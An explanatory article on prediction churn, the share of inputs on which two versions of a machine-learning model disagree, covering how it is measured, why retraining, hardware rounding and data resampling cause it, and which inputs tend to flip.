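# Prediction churn: why retrained, compressed and distilled models change individual predictions, and what reduces it

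## What is prediction churn, and how is it measured?

Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which two versions of a machine-learning model give different predictions. It is unrelated to customer churn, the business term for losing customers. A team that replaces a model normally checks that the new one is at least as accurate as the old one, but a model can pass that check and still change its answer on many inputs. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image-recognition networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting points. Each network labelled 78.3% of the test set correctly, but their labels differed on 10.4% of the test set.

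Most research on churn concerns classifiers. A classifier assigns an input (a photograph, a loan application, a molecule) to one class from a fixed list, usually by computing a probability for every class and picking the highest. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a set of labelled examples, and they retrain it when they have more data or a better training method. They may also compress it, for instance by quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Retraining and compression both produce a new version of the classifier, whose predictions can differ from the old version's.

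Distillation and ensembling come up repeatedly as possible remedies for churn. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) to match the predicted probabilities of another (the teacher), often mixed with the true labels. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models.

### Counting changed answers

The name dates from 2016, when Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, defined churn as the expected share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree. In symbols,

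churn(A, B) = P[A(x) ≠ B(x)],

where x is an input drawn at random from those the models will meet in use, and A(x) and B(x) are the classes that the two models predict for it. The 2016 formula covered two classes; Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, wrote it for any number. To estimate churn, a team runs both models on a large set of inputs, counts the inputs with different predictions and divides by the total. The true label appears nowhere in the formula. That makes churn cheap to measure, since unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful, but it also lumps a corrected mistake together with a fresh one.

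Cormier and colleagues illustrated the gap between churn and accuracy with an old model that is right on 90% of inputs and a new one that is right on 91%. In the best case, the new model keeps every correct answer of the old one and corrects a mistake on a further 1% of inputs, so churn is 1%. In the worst case, the two models never err on the same input, so they disagree on the 10% that the old model gets wrong and the 9% that the new one gets wrong, and churn is 19%.

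| Out of 100 inputs | Both right | Only the old model right | Only the new model right | Both wrong, same answer | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 90 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1% |
| Worst case | 81 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19% |

### The price of proving an improvement

The two cases look identical in a report of accuracy, but a team would pay very different prices to establish that the new model really is better. A fixed, labelled test set often cannot settle the matter. If a change to the model affects 0.1% of inputs, a test set of 10,000 contains about ten affected inputs, which is too few to judge by. So engineers often run both models over a huge unlabelled pool, collect the inputs on which the models disagree, and have people label a sample of those. Each labelled difference is a win or a loss for the new model. If the new model were no better, wins and losses would fall like heads and tails,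 and the team needs a tally lopsided enough to rule that out at the usual 5% level. Cormier and colleagues worked out how lopsided:

| Differences labelled | Wins needed | Ratio of wins to losses needed in the sample | True ratio needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.0 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 59 | 1.44 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

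In the best case, every difference is a win and ten labels are enough. In the worst case, a difference is a win with probability 10/19, or 52.6%, and Cormier and colleagues estimate that the team needs almost 1,000 labels. That estimate is low. Out of 1,000 such differences the team should expect 526 wins, one fewer than it needs for significance, so it would succeed only about half the time. For a 95% chance of success with 1,000 labels, the true ratio of wins to losses would have to be 1.23, and here it is 1.11. At this ratio, a 95% chance requires about 3,900 labels by the standard normal approximation.

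The same arithmetic applies to any update of a two-class model. If churn is C and the gain in accuracy is g, the new model is right in a fraction 1/2 + g/(2C) of the cases where the two models differ. The number of labels needed to distinguish that fraction from one half grows roughly as (C/g)², so a team that halves churn while keeping the whole gain needs about a quarter as many labels.

### Harm to users and to connected software

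People who work with a model learn where they can trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Paid online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and declining the advice earned nothing. The program's mistakes followed a simple rule that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through, the researchers swapped in a version that was right 85% of the time. Teams did better when the new version introduced no new mistakes. When it failed on objects that the old one had handled correctly, they did worse than teams that had kept the old, less accurate program. Because the researchers made the errors learnable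 and expensive, the game shows that a more accurate model can hurt a team, but not how often this happens in real workplaces.

Software can also depend on how a model handles particular inputs. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a finance department that reads receipts with a text-recognition model and checks the company names against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros for the letter o. If a more accurate version of the model happens to read those zeros as letters, the name no longer matches the list and the fraud goes undetected. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) raises similar concerns about lending and medicine, where an update may deny a loan to an applicant whom the previous version would have approved, or change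 a particular patient's treatment. These examples are hypothetical but plausible.

Chemists use classifiers to choose which molecules to make and test next. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) compares the ten candidates a model ranks highest before and after it is retrained on a different draw of the data. The overlap between the two shortlists (molecules on both lists divided by molecules on either) ranged from 0.03 to 0.56, depending on the dataset, which means the lists shared between almost none and about seven of their ten molecules.

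Churn also affects researchers who use one model to grade another system. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, using the same instructions, on judging how well a passage answers a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 raised exact agreement with human judges from 46.8% to 54.1% on one of two test collections and from 58.8% to 62.0% on the other. However, the paper reports that the newer version got 5.7% of the judgements that the older version had right wrong. A search engine's score in such an evaluation could therefore change when the grading model is updated, even if the search engine stays the same.

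### Negative flips, positive flips and new wrong answers

A flip is a change in the prediction for one input. Once the true labels are known, flips fall into separate groups. In a negative flip the old model was right and the new one is wrong; in a positive flip the old model was wrong and the new one is right. There remain the inputs on which both models are wrong but choose different wrong classes. Write N, P and W for the shares of all inputs in these groups. Then

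churn = N + P + W.

Now let R be the share of inputs that both models get right. The old model's accuracy is R + N and the new model's is R + P. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in accuracy = P − N.

The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips, so equal numbers of each leave accuracy unchanged. Yan and colleagues' two networks had the same accuracy, so their positive and negative flips must have been equal in number. Yan and colleagues therefore put the negative flips at 5.2% of all images, half of the 10.4% on which the networks differed. This halving assumes that every difference was a change between right and wrong. If some were changes between two wrong classes, the share of negative flips would be lower.

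When two models differ in accuracy, churn can still be much larger than the difference. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced the language model BERT-base with the larger BERT-large on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but negative flips were 2.82% of all inputs, eight times the gain. Positive flips were therefore about 3.17%, and because the task has only two classes, churn was the sum of the two, about 6%.

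With two classes, W is always zero because each input has only one wrong label. It can be large when there are more classes, and much of the literature leaves it out. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that it matters to users, who learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. A clerk who knows that a program files invoices under receipts can still find them. If the next version files them under contracts, it is no less accurate, but the clerk has to search for them again. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore propose a rate that counts every input whose prediction changed and is now wrong, which is N + W in the notation above.

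For tasks such as summarising, where almost any two outputs differ in wording, they score each model's output against a reference text instead of comparing the outputs with each other. They then count the inputs on which the new model scores lower.

### How far accuracy constrains churn

Churn is at least the difference between the two models' accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. The difference in accuracy is the size of P − N, which cannot exceed P + N and therefore cannot exceed churn, P + N + W. The upper limit holds because only one class is correct for each input, so at least one model is wrong wherever the two disagree. The share of inputs that at least one model gets wrong is at most the sum of the error rates.

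Two models with 90% and 91% accuracy can differ on as few as 1% of inputs (91 − 90) or as many as 19% (10 + 9). High accuracy caps churn, since two models that are each 99% accurate can differ on at most 2% of inputs. At more ordinary accuracies, the limits are too wide to be useful. For Yan and colleagues' networks, they allow churn of anything from 0 to 43.4%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who prove the upper limit, conclude that one cannot infer churn from accuracy and has to measure it separately. They point out that a training procedure with no randomness yields zero churn when repeated, however inaccurate the model is.

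### When the model's answers are themselves random

Counting flips assumes that each model always gives the same answer to the same input. Chatbots and other large language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If the old and new models each answer a question correctly half the time, comparing one answer from each will show a negative flip one time in four, even though the chance of a correct answer hasn't changed.

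Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, dealt with this by asking three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each of 900 questions fifty times. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. As a check, they shuffled the version labels a thousand times and reran the procedure, which then found no reliable changes.

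Xu and Wu compared three upgrades on three benchmarks and found both reliable gains and reliable losses in all nine comparisons. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points. The newer model did reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 2.0 points, with worse results on 13.3% of the prompts and better results on 10.7%. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which these models are often inconsistent and passed over several that the models nearly always get right or wrong, so the shares of reliable changes would probably be smaller on easier tasks.

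The measured change also depends on how strictly outputs are graded. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the instruction-following score dropped by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points when grading allowed small departures in format. Some of the apparent loss of ability under strict grading is therefore a change in format, though that change may still break a program that expects the old format.

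### Which two models?

The meaning of a churn figure depends on how the two models are related. Run-to-run churn compares models trained with the same procedure on the same data, so it isolates the effect of randomness in training, such as the choice of starting weights. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a small image classifier repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes. Accuracy stayed close to 91.7%, but pairs of runs predicted different classes for about 8% of the test pictures.

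Cross-sample churn is churn between models trained with the same procedure on different samples of the same population. Prastalo and Jablonka introduced the measure for chemistry, where datasets are small and a laboratory may have no deployed model to compare with. They could not draw new samples from nature, so they simulated them by drawing examples at random, with repeats allowed, from one training set of a given size. Each simulated sample had as many examples as that training set. They trained one model on each of ten such samples and compared all 45 pairs of models.

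Over nine datasets, the accuracy of two such models differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while the models disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. The redrawn training sets only approximate separate samples. Each contains only about 63% of the original examples, which should make the models less stable than they would be with a full sample. But any two sets share about 40% of the originals, which should make the models more alike than if they were trained on separate samples.

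Update churn is churn between a particular old model and its replacement, which may differ in anything, including data, input features, design and numerical precision. This is the churn users experience, but it mixes the effect of deliberate changes with the effect of simply training again. On four language tasks, Xie and colleagues replaced BERT-base with another BERT-base that differed only in its random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Negative flips ranged from 2.3% to 4.2% of all inputs. Replacing it with BERT-large gave 2.8% to 5.9%, and on one task the larger model caused slightly fewer negative flips than the change of seed. An upgrade's flips should therefore be compared with those from plain retraining before they are attributed to the upgrade.

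### Soft churn

Counting changed labels is a coarse way to compare two models. If a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and its successor gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the label changes even though the probabilities have barely moved. If the probabilities instead go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.51 and 0.49, the label stays the same even though the prediction has gone from near certainty to almost even odds. The two cases differ in the confidence margin, which is the gap between a model's probabilities for its two most likely classes.

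Soft churn measures the average distance between two models' predicted probabilities. For each example, Bhojanapalli and colleagues divide each model's probabilities by its largest probability, raise them to a power α, and take half the sum of the absolute differences between the models over all classes. With α = 1, the near-tie above scores 0.04 and the collapse of confidence scores 0.48. As α grows, the measure approaches ordinary churn. The researchers wanted to know whether churn came only from near-ties, in which case soft churn would be tiny. On CIFAR-10, soft churn was about 9%, slightly more than ordinary churn, so the probabilities themselves do change from run to run.

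A soft measure is also useful for training, which adjusts each weight in whichever direction lowers a numerical penalty. This requires a penalty that changes when the weights change slightly. The number of changed labels stays constant until a prediction crosses from one class to another, and then it jumps. Xie and colleagues met this problem when they tried to train a new model with few negative flips, so they replaced the flip rate with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities q lies from another set p. It is the sum over all classes of p·log(p/q), and it is zero when the two sets are identical. Because swapping p and q changes the result, Prastalo and Jablonka average both directions.

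A soft measure of churn can rank datasets differently from churn itself. Among Prastalo and Jablonka's nine datasets, the one on whether certain porous crystals withstand heat had the highest churn, 21.8%, and the lowest divergence, 0.38. A dataset on whether molecules cause mutations had the highest divergence, 1.12, but its churn was 15.2%. Near-ties probably explain the mismatch, because they can flip with only a small change in the probabilities, whereas divergence grows fastest when one model gives a high probability to an outcome that the other rates as unlikely.

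### Two versions of the negative flip rate

Researchers agree on what a negative flip is but use different denominators to calculate the rate. Yan and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Echterhoff and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the total number of inputs. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of inputs the old model got right, even though they cite Xie and colleagues for the underlying notion. The first rate is the chance that a random request used to work and now fails, while the second is the chance that a request fails now, given that it used to work. Both rates are useful, but they can be very different despite having the same name.

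Sheng and Lu tested two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of general knowledge. Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 correctly. Qwen3 was 2.1 percentage points more accurate overall, but it got 365 of those 1,245 wrong.

| What the 365 negative flips are divided by | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3,000 | 12.2% |
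| Inputs the old model got right | 1,245 | 29.3% |
| Inputs the new model gets wrong | about 1,692 | about 22% |
| Negative flips to expect if the two models erred independently | about 702 | about 52% |

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses the measure in the second-to-last row, negative flips as a share of the new model's errors, and finds values up to about 30%. Srivastava and colleagues use the complement of that share, which they call backward error compatibility. They recommend it because a nearly perfect new model will keep almost all of the old model's correct answers even if all its mistakes are new. Yan and colleagues use the ratio in the bottom row to compare datasets of different difficulty.

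The two main versions are easy to convert, because the rate over all inputs equals the rate over the old model's correct answers multiplied by the old model's accuracy. When the old model is 95% accurate, the two rates are nearly equal. Qwen2.5 was right on only 41.5% of these questions, so they differ by a factor of 2.4. The choice of version can also change how updates compare. When Sheng and Lu gave the same test to Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, they counted 277 negative flips among the 951 questions that the old model had answered correctly. That rate, 29.1%, is practically the same as for the Qwen update. Over all 3,000 questions, however, the Llama update looks clearly safer, with a rate of 9.2% against 12.2% for Qwen.

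None of these rates determines churn. In the Qwen example, the 2.1-point gain implies about 428 positive flips, and positive and negative flips together make up 26% of the answers. Both models were wrong on roughly 1,327 other questions, so churn was between 26%, if they always chose the same wrong option on those questions, and 71%, if they never did.

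## What makes two trainings of the same model disagree?

The classifiers in most churn research are neural networks, which turn an input into a prediction through layers of weighted sums. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training can run for hundreds of epochs.

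Training is random at several points. The starting weights are random numbers. The program shuffles the examples before each epoch, so the batches differ from run to run. In image recognition, it usually also crops and mirrors the pictures at random (data augmentation) to give the network more varied examples. Some networks use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. All these choices come from a random-number generator, and developers can repeat them by reusing the same seed.

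Rounding errors are harder to control. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most neural networks, split long sums among many cores. Some operations add the partial results in whatever order the cores finish, so the same program can give slightly different results from one run to the next.

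Random seeds don't control the order in which hardware adds numbers, and a different order can slightly change the rounded result. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in a single operation. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this reduces speed by about 15%, according to Summers and Dinneen.

### Fixing one source at a time

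In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured how much churn remained when they removed some of this randomness. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times in each setting. To keep the data constant, they prepared and stored all the batches in advance, so that every run used the same images in the same order with the same crops and reflections. They ran the experiment on both CPUs and GPUs.

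| Processor | Identical in all five runs | Accuracy | Churn | Soft churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Nothing | 91.66% | 7.96% | 9.23% |
| CPU | Starting weights | 91.56% | 5.74% | 6.71% |
| CPU | Order and augmentation | 91.73% | 7.87% | 9.13% |
| CPU | Starting weights, order and augmentation | 91.76% | 0% | 0% |
| GPU | Starting weights | 91.61% | 5.85% | 6.78% |
| GPU | Order and augmentation | 91.73% | 7.73% | 9.03% |
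| GPU | Starting weights, order and augmentation | 91.75% | 3.70% | 4.27% |

Using the same starting weights reduced churn by more than a quarter on the CPU. Using the same data order made almost no difference by itself, but once the starting weights were also the same, it removed all the remaining churn. The two effects are therefore not additive. Networks that start from different weights stay different even when they train on the same batches.

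With everything fixed, the CPU runs still had identical weights after 10,000 steps, but the weights of the GPU runs diverged within 100 steps and the finished networks disagreed on 3.7% of the test pictures. The GPU runs differed only in rounding, yet they had nearly half as much churn as the CPU runs with nothing fixed.

### How a tiny difference grows

Even when a training run can be repeated exactly, changing one source of randomness can alter as many predictions as changing all of them. Summers and Dinneen showed this with a 14-layer network that reached 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each source, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that source and compared them in pairs. Churn was 10.7% when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% for the order of the examples, 10.7% for augmentation and 10.5% for GPU rounding. It was 10.7% when all of them varied together.

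Summers and Dinneen then kept everything else fixed and changed a single starting weight by one bit, the smallest change the computer can store (from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, for example). Networks that differed only in this way disagreed on 10.6% of the test pictures. In one pair, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

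The sources have similar effects because anything that alters even one weight sets off the same growth, and further randomness adds little. The result also held for a larger network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where a one-bit change gave 20.6% churn and all sources together gave 20.7%. But on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, the one-bit change caused about half as much churn as all the sources together (0.30% against 0.56%).

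A small difference between two training runs can grow even in a model with a single weight w. Suppose the loss is (w² − 1)², which has two lowest points, at w = 1 and w = −1, and a hump between them at w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each training step near the top of the hump multiplies w by about 1.4. Two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 therefore move apart and settle at 1 and −1 within 25 steps. If the loss were (w − 1)², which has only one lowest point, each step would shrink the gap between the runs by a fifth.

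The loss of a neural network has many low points. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (Bahri and Jiang, 2021) argues that this worsens the effects of randomness in training. Linear models, which have no layers between input and output, behave like the example with one lowest point. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, no test predictions changed. When they added one intermediate layer, the instability returned.

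Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when training is most sensitive. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, disturbed the copy's weights once, and then trained both with identical data and arithmetic. They measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises along that line, the networks have settled in separate valleys. Early in training, disturbing a single weight reliably led to separate valleys, but this effect faded quickly as training went on. Unlike in the one-weight example, the distance between the two sets of weights did not grow exponentially.

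Summers and Dinneen found that sensitivity declines much more slowly. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let one source of randomness vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when that source varied from the start. The two findings are compatible because Kwok and colleagues disturbed training once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let in fresh randomness at every later step. Networks in the same valley can still differ in their predictions. Removing randomness from only the early part of training is therefore unlikely to reduce churn much.

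The two experiments from 2021 conflict over rounding, which accounted for practically all the disagreement in Summers and Dinneen's networks but less than half in Bhojanapalli and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Bhojanapalli and colleagues raised the step size gradually over the first 15 epochs, and Summers and Dinneen over only three. Kwok and colleagues found that a longer warm-up makes training more stable, though not completely. But they also found shallower networks more stable, and Summers and Dinneen's network was the shallower one, so depth would have the opposite effect. Neither team tested what caused the difference, so the share of churn that comes from rounding probably has to be measured for each training recipe.

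### Changes in the training data

Retraining often brings in new data, which can change predictions even when the training method is stable. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) showed this with logistic regression, a linear method that estimates the probability of an outcome. They simulated patients whose risk depended on one measurement, added ten irrelevant measurements, and fitted a separate model to each of 1,000 samples of 100 patients. They then applied all the models to the same people.

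For one person whose true risk was about 0.5, the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. The average over the whole population varied much less, falling between about 0.42 and 0.58 for 95% of the models, so checking only average risk would have missed most of the instability. Even with 5,000 patients in each sample, estimates for a person with a true risk of 0.5 could be off by about 0.1 in either direction.

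Riley and Collins found a similar pattern in records of 40,830 heart-attack patients. They fitted a model to predict death within 30 days from seven facts about each patient, refitted it on random resamples of the same records, and compared the estimated risks. With all the patients, the refitted models' estimates differed from the original's by 0.0027 on average. With a subset of 300 patients, 21 of whom had died, the average difference was 0.03. With the smaller set, a patient whose original estimate was 0.5 could get anything from 0.1 to 0.8 from a refitted model.

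The choice of model also mattered. Riley and Collins used 752 of the patients to build a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The average difference was 0.047 with the software's default settings and fell to 0.019 when they limited each tree to three levels of decisions. The risk of churn is higher when a flexible model is trained on a small dataset, which is consistent with the high churn Prastalo and Jablonka found on resampled chemistry data.

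### Seeds in fine-tuned language models

Developers usually take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text (a pretrained model) and fine-tune it, training it further on examples of their task. All the fine-tuned versions share most of their starting weights. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random starting weights. However, their stability varied greatly between tasks, and in some cases more pretraining made a language model less stable.

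Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured the churn that remains. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five different seeds on each of 13 tasks and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows five of the tasks. Churn is 100% minus the agreement they report.

| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Churn |
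|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 4.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? (WiC) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% |
| Does one statement follow from another? (RTE) | 69.6% | 18.22 | 28.2% |
| Which of two causes or effects is more plausible? (COPA) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32.4% |

On QQP, accuracy hardly changed between seeds, but pairs of runs disagreed on one question in 25. The highest churn figures need more caution, because a standard deviation of 18 points on RTE suggests that some of the five runs failed to learn the task at all, which an accuracy check would catch. Agreement tended to be higher with larger training sets, but the correlation was only 0.41. The experiment covers only one fairly old and small model, so it doesn't establish how much current chatbots would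 vary.

Seeds can also affect how safe a fine-tuned model is. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five fine-tunings of a small Llama model that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, the model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. This is an overall score, so it doesn't show how many individual replies changed.

### Which inputs flip?

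Bhojanapalli and colleagues also measured churn over ten ordinary runs on each of several datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and separated the inputs a model classified correctly from those it misclassified. CIFAR-100 consists of small pictures, like CIFAR-10, but has 100 classes. The networks had 56 layers for the two CIFAR sets and 50 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn, all inputs | Churn, correctly classified | Churn, wrongly classified |
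|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.97% | 5.72% | 2.62% | 53.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.26% | 26.77% | 11.42% | 68.77% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.22% | 5.87% | 44.77% |

Churn was far higher on inputs the model got wrong. On ImageNet, these were 24% of inputs but accounted for about 70% of churn. Correct predictions changed 5.87% of the time. Multiplying that rate by the accuracy gives negative flips on about 4.5% of all ImageNet inputs. Positive flips were equally common, because the runs had equal accuracy on average. On another 6.3% of inputs, both models were wrong but chose different classes. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the same calculation puts such disagreements at 0.8% of inputs.

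The confidence margin helps explain which inputs flip. Let p and q be the probabilities that two models assign to the classes for one input, and let the distance between them be the sum of |p − q| over all classes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that the models can predict different classes only if

distance > the smaller of the two confidence margins.

Suppose model A prefers class a and model B prefers class b. In A's probabilities, a leads b by at least A's margin, and in B's, b leads a by at least B's margin. Moving from A's probabilities to B's means closing the first lead and opening the second, so the probabilities of the two classes must change by a total of at least the sum of the margins. This condition is stricter than the published one, which only requires the distance between the two models' probabilities to exceed the smaller margin.

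Here are two inputs for a model with three classes. The probabilities move by the same total distance in both.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Margins of A and B | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low margin | 0.45, 0.43, 0.12 | 0.43, 0.46, 0.11 | 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.06 | The prediction flips |
| High margin | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.92 and 0.86 | 0.06 | A flip is impossible |

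Model B's probabilities would have to be at a distance of at least 0.92 from model A's to flip the prediction on the high-margin input. Probabilities of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02, at a distance of 0.94, would flip it. A distance large enough to allow a flip does not guarantee one. If model B gave the low-margin input probabilities of 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12, the distance would be 0.10, but the prediction would stay the same because the change would favour the class that was already ahead.

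Churn can therefore fall if margins grow or if the two models' probabilities move closer together, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues designed their remedies to bring about these changes. Low margins probably also explain much of the churn on wrongly classified inputs, since models tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

A high margin offers less protection when training is very unstable. For each patient, Riley and Collins calculated the share of refitted models that put the patient on the opposite side of a decision threshold from the original model. Patients near the threshold are the most likely to switch, but with small samples the share could be large even for patients whose original estimates were far from it.

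### Different answers from identical weights

Rounding can also change a model's answers after training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers can set it to choose the most probable token at every step. This is called greedy decoding, and it should always give the same answer to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab tested it by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

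Thinking Machines Lab traces the varying output of language models in use to the way servers handle requests. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers instead blame the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish their work, but the company says the calculations that produce an answer normally avoid additions whose order depends on timing. When it replaced the relevant code with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. With the new code, a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes adopting the method in SGLang, a program for running language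 models, gives the same explanation.

Numerical precision determines how large the rounding errors are. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. On a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of this model's outputs differed somewhere between the setups when it used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with only 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers.

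The margin argument applies to each token a language model generates. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Longer answers are more likely to contain a flip. If each token had a 0.1% chance of flipping, independently of the others, about 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one. After the first flip, the model continues a different text, so later differences can be much larger than a rounding error.

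Responses with different wording can still reach the same final answer. In BF16, the reasoning model's accuracy on the same mathematics problems had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the 12 setups, though the share of individual answers that changed could be higher. The standard deviation was 9.15 points on a harder mathematics test, which has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

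Using 32-bit numbers throughout takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore tried storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. This used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and kept the share of differing outputs below 3.4%.

Code that gives the same result for every batch size can still give different results on different hardware. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the factors that can change low-level arithmetic. A team can therefore cause churn by moving a model to new chips or updating its software, even if the weights stay the same.

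## How much disagreement is unavoidable?

Two separately trained neural networks often disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for pairs of networks trained on different samples of data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for pairs trained on identical data with different random seeds. Accuracy alone does not guarantee this, since two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anything from 0% to 20%.

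In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and averaged the results over 100 networks in each setting.

| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Churn was slightly above the error rate when the networks were trained on different data, and about a tenth below it when they were trained on the same data. Churn and the error rate also rose and fell together when the researchers changed the network's width, depth or batch size. If this held for all models, a team could reduce churn only by making its models more accurate.

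The experiments described in the previous sections fit the pattern only in part.

| Models compared | Error rate | Churn | Churn divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | 10.0% | 10.7% | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10 (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 26.7% | 26.8% | 1.00 |
| ImageNet (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 24.0% | 15.2% | 0.63 |
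| Matching questions, fine-tuned RoBERTa (Zhou and colleagues) | 8.0% | 4.0% | 0.50 |
| Yes-or-no questions, fine-tuned RoBERTa (Zhou and colleagues) | 14.9% | 5.2% | 0.35 |

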